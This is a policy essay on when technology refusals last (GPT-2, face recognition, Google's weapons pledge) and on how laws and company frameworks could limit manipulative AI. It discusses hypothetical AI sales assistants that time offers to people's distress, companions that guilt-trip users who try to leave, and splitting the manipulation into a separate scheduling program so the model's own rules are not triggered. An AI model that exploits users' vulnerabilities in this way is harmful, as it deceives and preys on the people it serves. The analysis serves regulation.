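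Heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit, is closer to such a test. Many countries prohibit it, and leading scientists had called it irresponsible given what was then known. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No clinic openly sells the procedure, but in 2025 several American start-ups said they were researching it. They present safety as the remaining obstacle, which suggests that the moral agreement against it is weaker than the agreement against cloning.

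Governments have also given up a weapon that was nearly ready. By 1995 a Chinese company was marketing a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the US Army was developing one that soldiers could fix to a rifle. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against such weapons, and in October 1995 states agreed to a protocol that bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It also forbids selling them. The US Army cancelled its laser that year, and no army has openly fielded one since. Armies gave up little under the ban, because they have many other ways to disable a soldier and may still use lasers to aim weapons or dazzle people temporarily.

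### GPT-2

GPT-2 was the first language model that a developer publicly refused to release because of what people might do with it. It was weak by today's standards, often needing several attempts to write a good page and sometimes describing fires burning under water. OpenAI still feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced that the company would release only a version less than a tenth of the full size.

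OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the full model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. It gave up little money, since it had no products to sell, and it gained a lot of attention. Some critics called withholding the model a publicity stunt.

In May, OpenAI began releasing larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and sharing the biggest ones with selected researchers. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Some of them also withheld their copies. Connor Leahy, then a computer science student in Munich, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He decided against it after talking to OpenAI. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and the makers of a similar model called Grover also kept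 their largest versions private.

One group was enough to undo all this. In August, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before published a full-sized copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the computing cost at about $50,000 and argued that a model so easy to copy was more useful to defenders if everyone had it. Google had given free computing time to both this group and Leahy, so it alone could have made replication considerably harder.

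OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, less than nine months after withholding it. By then other developers had published larger ones. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, had said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the staged release did little good in this case because the work was easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Huyen's assessment seems about right, since Google followed much the same pattern with Gemini 4 Argon in 2026.

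### Face recognition

Face recognition is a harder test than GPT-2, because several companies already had products and customers. On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company no longer sold general-purpose face recognition software and opposed the technology's use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Within days, Amazon suspended sales of its system to the police, at first for a year and later indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police forces until a national law regulated the technology. Congress passed no such law in the next five years.

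IBM lost little money when it stopped selling general-purpose face recognition software in 2020, since the business had reportedly brought in hardly any revenue. Police forces that wanted face recognition bought it from specialists such as Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the internet to build its database. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million for a British government biometrics system that included face matching. IBM replied that the system wasn't the general-purpose software it had renounced and would not be used for mass surveillance. The reply may be accurate, but few readers of the 2020 announcement would have expected the contract.

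In November 2021 Meta shut down the Facebook system that recognised people in users' photographs. It said it would delete the faceprints of more than a billion people, which are numerical descriptions of faces that software can compare. The company cited public concern and unclear rules, but it had also just paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law, so its motives were at least mixed. It kept the underlying technology, and by 2024 it was using face matching again to catch fraudulent adverts that showed celebrities.

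In 2026 Meta came close to releasing something more ambitious. On 4 June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that the app for Meta's camera glasses contained an unreleased feature called NameTag. Once switched on, it would tell the wearer when the glasses recognised someone. The app had more than 50 million downloads, and Meta had been adding the code since January while saying publicly that it was still thinking the matter through. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that the feature would also have saved to the wearer's phone the faces of people it failed to recognise.

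Meta had never activated the feature. It removed the code the day after WIRED's report but denied any connection. A spokesman told WIRED that "no final decision has been made on what to do here, if anything" (quoted in Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code*, 2026). But WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* found that the company also held an active licence, covering up to 10 million faces, for software from Rank One, a supplier to the US Defense Department.

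The main change since 2021 was the product. Recognising friends in holiday photographs was a minor convenience on a social network, but the ability to name strangers might sell a lot of glasses. The passers-by being identified would have no say in the sale. Journalists could find the code only because Meta had put it on people's phones rather than keeping it on its own computers, where nobody outside the company would have seen it.

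### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google said it would let the contract lapse. In June it published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with the military in other areas.

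The pledge had some effect. That October, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway. The Pentagon found other companies to continue Maven.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, said that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supported national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted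 principles of international law and human rights.

This is close to the argument that if Google doesn't build the weapons it had renounced, authoritarian states will. It doesn't claim that the weapons had become harmless. It may be a good reason to arm a democracy, but Google could have made the same argument in 2018. Since then, its rivals had loosened their own restrictions. OpenAI removed a blanket ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November. By 2025, keeping the pledge would have left Google more or less alone in turning down the work it ruled out.

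The change also made Google's conduct harder to judge, because whether a company has exercised appropriate oversight is more open to dispute than whether it is building a weapon. Anthropic's 2026 refusal to allow the Pentagon two uses of its technology shows that a narrow, specific limit can survive a great deal of pressure, although this one has been under pressure for only about a year.

### What the lasting refusals had in common

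The ratings in the table are rough judgements. The suppliers column counts those who could have provided the technology within a year or two of the refusal.

| Refusal | Profit at stake | Possible suppliers | Visibility of violations | Force of law | Moral consensus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Unclear then, large later | Dozens of laboratories | High among scientists | None | Strong on pausing | Ended as intended after seven months |
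| Human cloning, 1997 | Small | Few | Fairly high | Strong in many countries | Strong | Holding |
| Heritable editing | Possibly large | Many | Moderate | Strong in many countries | Fairly strong | Holding, with one known breach |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Small | Several arms makers | High if armies use them | Treaty | Strong | Holding |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Small | More than five groups | High once published | None | Weak | Ended within nine months |
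| Face recognition, 2020–21 | Small for IBM, possibly large for Meta | Many | Low | Patchy | Divided | Partly kept, while others sold it |
| Google's pledge, 2018 | Large | Many | Low | None | Divided | Dropped in 2025 |

The three refusals that still hold are the three backed by strong laws or a treaty. If law made no difference, the chance of this match would be one in 35. That figure overstates the evidence, because these are famous cases rather than a random sample, and it is easy to rate a law as strong when one already knows that people obeyed it. The same three also had a broad moral consensus behind them, so nobody can tell from them whether the law made the refusals last or only reflected what people already thought. There was also little money to be made in two of them.

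A legal ban alone can fail to contain a technology. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but its technology still spread abroad. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites this as a sign that it is hard to restrict technologies that bring large economic gains. However, the English bans had no moral justification that a foreign manufacturer would accept, and every country that broke them grew richer as a result.

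The table has no example of one company's refusal keeping a product from people who wanted it. When many others could supply the technology and no law stopped them, they did. This fits the replaceability argument, which holds that a refusal changes little if others will supply the same thing. IBM's exit from facial recognition, for example, did little for people whom the police wanted to identify.

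Maas sees further reasons for caution about AI. Earlier developers found it easier to abandon a technology when it needed years of uncertain work before they could sell anything, or when a single institution controlled it. AI developers can sell each improvement as they make it, and many organisations are working on AI at once. Korzekwa notes that preventing people from using a technology can also slow its development. When countries built fewer nuclear power stations, for example, they learned less about building them cheaply. A ban on persuasive chatbots might not slow development, because developers would keep improving the general models behind them.

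The clothes shop's sales assistant resembles face recognition much more than a blinding laser, because many suppliers could build it, it would make money, and outsiders would struggle to see what it was doing. A legal ban with inspectors would make its behaviour easier to see and reduce the profit. Moral consensus may be less of a problem, since hardly anyone defends using a person's sleeplessness to sell them a coat.

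### What people did with the time

Defenders of temporary restraint can reasonably reply that a refusal can be worthwhile even if it doesn't last. One that ends after nine months still gives everyone nine months, though the value of that time depends on how they use it.

The biologists used their seven-month pause well. They had a fairly precise problem, how to keep altered organisms inside the laboratory, and at Asilomar they matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. One idea was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than feared. Critics complain that the scientists left out the wider ethical questions about genetic engineering. The pause was long enough to work on containment but probably too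 short for those questions.

OpenAI and its partners also used the time before GPT-2's full release to study its risks, though they achieved less. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from *The New York Times*. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. When OpenAI published the full version, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and released a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the model's output.

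A detector that catches 95 per cent of machine-written articles can still be wrong about most of the articles it flags. Suppose it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of human writing, and that one article in 100 comes from a machine. Out of 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six flagged articles would be human-written. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. Over the nine months, researchers learned more about the problem but did not develop a defence against it.

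People still disagree about whether the caution was justified. In 2025 OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AI to advance in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, rejected this account. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes his worry that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act". Brundage has a point, because a precaution can be reasonable when it is taken even if it later proves unnecessary. But false alarms do reduce goodwill. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, recounts that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later compared predicting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about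 what will happen but wrong about when.

Delay can also make later restraint harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they come to agree that they should, because powerful chips are spreading to more countries and researchers keep publishing ways to train models across scattered computers. It argues that governments can act now to preserve that ability. On this view, if a company holds back a model for a year and nobody uses the time to prepare, the world may be less able to control the next one.

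A delay could give legislators a chance to act before every shop depends on the sales assistant, even though more testing would not answer the objection to it. Congress did not act when Microsoft gave it a similar chance with face recognition.

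## Proposed limits, and whether the line can be drawn

A legislature that wanted to ban the AI sales assistant would have to define exactly what it was forbidding. This is hard because a model needs much the same skills to manipulate people as to help them, and nobody knows how to build one that understands people well enough to teach them but not well enough to exploit them. A tutor works out what a pupil wrongly believes about fractions and picks the example most likely to change her mind. A negotiator who notices that the other side is tired can suggest a break or push for a signature.

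Making models less perceptive in general would be wasteful. Suppose a model's understanding of people does £10 of good in teaching for every £3 of harm in selling, a net gain of £7. If developers made it half as perceptive and both effects halved, the net gain would fall to £3.50. A rule that stopped nine-tenths of the manipulation and wrongly blocked a tenth of the teaching would leave £9 of good and 30p of harm, a net gain of £8.70. So even a crude rule can do more net good than a less perceptive model, if somebody can write one that usually distinguishes teaching from manipulation.

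### Where a limit can fall

Developers and governments can limit how companies train a model, who gets it, what people use it for, how the product behaves or how the seller earns money.

| Limit on | Example | What it can separate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Never reward a model for changing minds | Models built to persuade from general ones | Manipulation by a general model |
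| Release | Sell only to vetted buyers | Known buyers from strangers | A respectable buyer with a bad purpose |
| Uses | No offers timed by a customer's distress | A bank's protective tool from a shop's sales tool | Uses that nobody can observe |
| Design features | No guilt-tripping when a user says goodbye | A bad tactic from the rest of the product | The same effect from a different tactic |
| Business model | No commission on an adviser's sales | Sellers with a conflict of interest from those without | Manipulation for other motives |

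Limits on training are less thorough than they sound. A developer can decline to train a model for persuasion, or to have it pick the draft most likely to change someone's mind. But a general model also learns about persuasion from the novels, adverts and letters in its training data, and anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it. Limits on uses fit the moral objection better, because the objection is to what the shop does with its knowledge of customers.

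A good limit prevents the wrong it targets while preserving the capability's benefits. Outsiders can check whether companies comply with it, and it remains workable despite competition from companies that would rather ignore it.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The most ambitious legal attempt to draw this line is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, it bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive methods with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which draws on guidelines the European Commission published in February 2025, sets out what a regulator would have to establish if the clothes shop moved to Dublin.

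The regulator would first show that somebody had put the system on the market or used it. The supplier put it on the market and the shop used it, so both are potentially liable. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Act does not apply to development and laboratory testing before a product reaches the market, so the research behind the assistant would have been legal.

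The Commission counts a technique as manipulative if it exploits biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situational factors that make people easier to influence. A sleepless night and a quarrel with a son are both situational factors. The ban can apply even if the supplier never meant the software to exploit anyone, unless the effect was incidental and the supplier had taken suitable precautions. The Act therefore covers software that learns by itself when people are easier to influence, which some philosophical theories of manipulation do not.

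The technique must also materially distort behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to one they would not otherwise have made. The shop's purchases rose by a fifth, so about 20 of every 120 would not have happened without the assistant. That is good evidence about the customers as a group, and the Act covers groups, but nobody can tell whether the woman's coat was among the 20.

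The case probably fails the harm requirement, because the distorted behaviour must cause significant financial, physical or psychological harm, or be reasonably likely to. A customer who buys a good coat at a fair price and can return it has not suffered much harm. The student who spends her loan on clothes has a stronger claim. DLA Piper (2025) notes that, according to the Commission, the ban does not in principle cover applications that are unlikely to cause significant harm.

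Many small losses do not necessarily count as significant harm, even when their total is large. If ten million customers each spent £30 a year on clothes that the assistant had talked them into, the total would be £300 million. The Commission does consider scale and cumulative effects, but, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the effects on individuals must still be material and significant. A supplier could therefore stay below the threshold by taking a little from each customer, as Glover's bandits did when they took one bean from every plate.

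Finally, the regulator would need a plausible causal link between the technique, the purchases and the harm. The shop's own sales tests might show that the technique led to purchases, if the regulator could obtain them.

A companion provision forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with adverts for predatory loans. The student might qualify, but insomnia and family quarrels are not among the listed grounds, and this provision also requires significant harm.

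The harm test allows a great deal of useful persuasion, and so does the Commission's idea of lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as long as the system's aims and workings are clear. The shop could therefore defend itself by posting a notice that explains how it times its offers. However, the ban also covers techniques that people know about but cannot resist, so a court would have to decide whether an exhausted customer who had read the notice could resist.

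Older consumer law may apply to the shop more easily. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from knowingly exploiting a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a customer's judgement. A regulator has to prove only that the practice is likely to affect the customer's decision, not that it causes significant harm. A bereavement would surely be grave enough, though one bad night might not be.

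Enforcement has been slow. National authorities are mainly responsible for it and can fine companies up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in August 2026 that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their point of contact for market surveillance was. At EU level, the unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff when new powers over the largest models took effect in August, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The rules' first test, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described it in October, did not concern manipulation. How the ban applies to a case like the shop's therefore depends on the Commission's guidance,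 which does not bind courts.

### The ban on nudification apps

A newer ban in the same Act shows that a line is easier to draw when a capability does more harm the better it works. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, who helped steer the change through Parliament, as saying the apps had "the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, most of them women.

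Under the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the law if making such images is its system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks the law if it lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification. A business that uses someone else's system is liable only if it uses that system to make such images. The maximum fines are the same as those for manipulation.

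The EU ban on AI nudification apps lets ordinary image generators stay on sale, but their makers must add protections. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. People can still use AI to design a swimsuit, or to retouch a nude photograph without exposing more of the person in it.

The law contains no separate test of significant harm, because the legislators decided that the act itself was wrong. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, since an inspector can look at an image and ask the person in it whether they agreed. The sales assistant is harder to check, because its message may be an ordinary remark about a coat, and what makes it wrong is the reason it was sent at three in the morning.

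The line also depends heavily on consent, which separates a model who agreed to pose for an artist from a classmate whose photograph someone took from the internet. The ban is less effective against people who run a downloaded AI model at home. The Act does not regulate personal, non-professional use, so other laws have to cover it.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Developers' own rules on manipulation mostly address much greater dangers than those in shopping. In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it had added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches the threshold if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations in a way that could reasonably add to harm on a severe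 scale.

In the April 2026 version, Google DeepMind labels its manipulation threshold "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. The company added lower warning levels for some less extreme risks, including biological weapons, but none for manipulation. It recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for a model that crosses the manipulation threshold. It reasons that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so security measures that seriously slowed innovation would not be justified.

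The threshold would rarely apply to the sales assistant, since clothes are not a high-stakes matter. It does preserve the benefits, because the company can still sell a model that crosses the threshold once it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Outsiders would find the threshold hard to check, because the company decides what counts as a substantial change in belief and whether its safeguards are adequate.

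The framework also allows for the argument that someone else will sell the capability anyway. When DeepMind assesses the risk of a release, it may consider whether rival models are similarly capable and have weak safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if two companies both use it, each can cite the other's weak safeguards as a reason not to strengthen its own. DeepMind says some of its protections will do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

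The framework also leaves a gap around the developer's own staff. It requires safeguards against misuse only when the company releases a model to outsiders, and it accepts background checks and access restrictions as enough protection against insiders. Someone who shares Pettit's worry about power that is held but not used would want an outside body to control any setting that could shift the opinions of a hundred million users.

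### OpenAI's retreat from a persuasion threshold

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as one of four main dangers and barred the release of any model that still scored "high" on one of them after safeguards. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion because the model's political messages were more persuasive than professionally written ones in three of twelve comparisons.

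In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of covert influence campaigns.

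OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion fails, but the last one is the most likely. Later experiments give the company some support, since the effect of a single conversation had mostly faded within ten months. But a country cannot easily rerun an election after a chatbot's influence on voters has worn off. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change looked like a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. About a year later, AI out-argued debate champions. Such a model might well have counted as high-risk under the old rules, which would have forced OpenAI to weaken it or keep it off the market.

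OpenAI's documents now cover manipulation again, partly for legal reasons. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its obligations under Californian and European rules, and an EU code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers should assess. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework sets three tiers of danger each for hacking, for biological and similar weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

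Monitoring is preferable in some ways because it can detect a campaign when a thousand fake accounts post the same lie, even if no single message would reveal it, while a test before release cannot show who will buy the model. But monitoring starts after the first people have been manipulated, and it does not work on models that customers run on their own computers. The framework's definition of severe harm also includes risks such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, which are very different from small wrongs to ten million shoppers.

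OpenAI handles competition more carefully than DeepMind does. It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. But it promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. A public announcement would at least let critics see when OpenAI had lowered its requirements because of competition.

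### Rules for how a model treats its users

OpenAI moved persuasion into its rules for model behaviour, which it publishes as the *Model Spec* (2025). These rules include a red line against using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. They also forbid models from pursuing extra revenue for OpenAI. For example, if a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the model should say that the free plan may be enough.

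The proposed limit still allows a model to sell. In one example, a shop instructs the model to steer customers towards its own products, and the model complies politely. This seems a sensible place for the line, since customers expect a shop's assistant to favour the shop but not to record when they are most vulnerable.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged. The new version makes human agency one of five central values. Newsroom America (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can help them consider whether they will regret it, but it should not treat its prediction that they will as their decision not to send it.

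That is good advice for an assistant that people consult about their quarrels and romances. But most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. An adult who wants a verdict on her partner can probably still insist on one, which respects her freedom but gives her no practice in judging for herself. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

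Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It limits Claude to legitimate means of influencing people, such as evidence, sound argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It says Claude is probably manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or if it expects they would be upset to find out. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does for their customers, but they may not use it against those customers by exploiting their emotions or inventing urgency. The constitution also says people should return to Claude only as they would to a friend who improves their lives, and not out of compulsion.

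Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model follows rules, because they can compare its replies with the text. A model that relies on character may respond better to a trick that nobody anticipated, much as Aristotle thought practical wisdom could deal with particular cases that no general rule covers. However, a requirement that a model have good character would be hard to enforce against a company in court.

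The rules in both documents could fail to stop the sales assistant. The supplier could write a separate program that detects when a customer cannot sleep, then ask Claude or GPT for a friendly, truthful message about a coat. The language model could comply with this innocent-looking request without breaking its rules, because the manipulation happens in the scheduling program. The model's developer would have to look at the whole product to catch it, for example by requiring business customers to explain how they choose when to send messages.

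### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators have found it easier to regulate particular features of AI companions. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, has similar rules on suicide, requires companies to remind children to take a break at least every three hours, and lets people sue if they are harmed.

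Compliance with these laws is easy to check, and they place very little burden on companies that make harmless companions. But they do little to prevent manipulation. The seventy-year-old widower already knows that his companion is software, so a reminder will not help him if the companion sounds hurt when he tries to cancel. An earlier draft of the California bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people playing slot machines, but legislators removed that part before the bill passed.

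Washington State passed a stricter law for children in 2026, House Bill 2225. It targets techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with the software, such as pretending to be distressed when a child wants to leave. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would forbid companies from designing software to make users dependent or to replace human contact. In October 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed banning AI companions for minors altogether.

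The rule about leaving is the most promising of these. An inspector can say goodbye to an app a thousand times and count how often it tries to make the user feel guilty, which is roughly what researchers at Harvard did. The rule would bind every company selling in the state, so honest companies would no longer lose customers to apps that make leaving painful. The Chinese draft is broader but harder to enforce, since a company can easily deny that dependence was its goal.

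A complete ban for minors is simpler still, but it would take AI companions away from isolated teenagers who benefit from them. A ban makes more sense for products that are likely to stop children from developing a skill.

### A duty of loyalty

A law could require companies to act in their users' interests instead of listing forbidden tricks. Doctors and lawyers already have such duties. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed that companies should not use people's data or design products in ways that conflict with the interests of those who trust them. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues applied the idea to AI in 2020, arguing that a system that appears to serve its user should not secretly serve someone else.

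The duty of loyalty would cover manipulation that legislators had not anticipated. An AI agent that shops for the woman would have to tell her that her old coat is fine, even if its owner lost a commission. The duty also would not rule out useful products, since a loyal adviser could be as persuasive as possible on her behalf.

The duty fits the shop's own assistant less well. Customers do not expect a salesperson to be loyal to them, and a shop could hardly function if its staff had to recommend cheaper competitors. A legislature might impose the duty only on products that present themselves as the user's adviser or friend. A court might include the sales assistant, because its friendly tone and memory of private remarks encourage customers to trust it as they would a friend. The supplier could then avoid the duty by making the assistant sound more like a salesperson.

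Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more general objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit when users stay longer and reveal more. A court would have to decide whether the duty to shareholders or the duty to users prevails, and a vague standard might leave a harmful business model intact while making the company look trustworthy. A statute could settle the conflict by putting users first, but judges would still have to decide what a user's interests are, for example when the widower says he is happier with his companion and his daughter says he is not.

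### Pay that depends on engagement

Regulators can avoid some of these disputes by removing the incentive for disloyalty. Britain banned commissions from investment firms to financial advisers at the end of 2012, so that clients would pay for advice directly. The United States forbids lenders to pay mortgage brokers more for arranging loans on worse terms. A law could likewise forbid AI shopping agents to take commission from sellers, or companies to tie staff bonuses to the time people spend with a chatbot.

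Auditors can check contracts and payrolls much more easily than they can check whether a reply was manipulative. But the British ban left many people with modest savings without advice because they did not want to pay a fee. If AI companies could not earn money from commissions or attention, some poorer users might similarly lose a free assistant.

Bonuses are also only part of the incentive. A company that pays its engineers flat salaries still earns more when subscribers cannot bring themselves to leave. A ban on commission would not stop the sales assistant either, because the supplier could charge a fixed monthly fee, and the shop would pay it as long as sales stayed a fifth higher.

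### A narrower rule for the sales assistant

A law modelled on the nudification ban could deal with the assistant better. It could forbid anyone to sell or use an AI system that detects when a particular person's judgement is impaired and uses this to time or word a commercial offer, unless that person has explicitly consented in advance. Nobody would have to prove significant harm. As with nudification, a supplier would be liable if such targeting was the product's purpose, or a foreseeable result that the supplier had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

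Such a rule would prohibit the offers to the woman who could not sleep and the man who had quarrelled with his son. It would allow a tutor to persuade a pupil, a shop to recommend a warmer coat, and a bank to delay a large payment at night. It would also let an app frighten the smoker who asked it to, because he consented.

Inspectors could partly check compliance from outside. They might create 1,000 fictional customers with identical tastes, half of whom mention that they are sleeping badly. If 40 per cent of that half received an offer in the small hours, compared with 5 per cent of the others, the shop would need to explain the difference. An assistant that works from years of real purchases might not react to fictional customers, so inspectors would also need the right to see its records.

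Some cases would still be difficult. Suppose a traveller's flight is cancelled at midnight and an app immediately offers her a hotel room. The app is responding to her situation when she is exhausted, but she also badly wants a bed. A court would have to decide whether the offer met a need or took advantage of a weakness. Courts already make comparable judgements when they set aside contracts for undue influence, and uncertainty about the hotel offer is no reason to permit what happened with the coat.

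Political persuasion needs a different rule, because a ban on persuasive messages to voters would threaten free speech. The law could instead require campaigns to label their chatbots and publish what the chatbots tell voters, so that opponents can answer. EU rules already require labels and a public archive for online political adverts. Campaigns could still argue well, but would find it much harder to tell a million voters different things in private.

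No comparable rule is available for assistants that take over people's judgement when asked to. If someone asks a chatbot every evening whether to forgive her sister, no individual answer is wrong, so an inspector would find nothing to forbid. Schools can restrict such tools for children. Developers can make the tools ask for the user's own view before offering theirs, but adults who find this irritating will probably turn it off.
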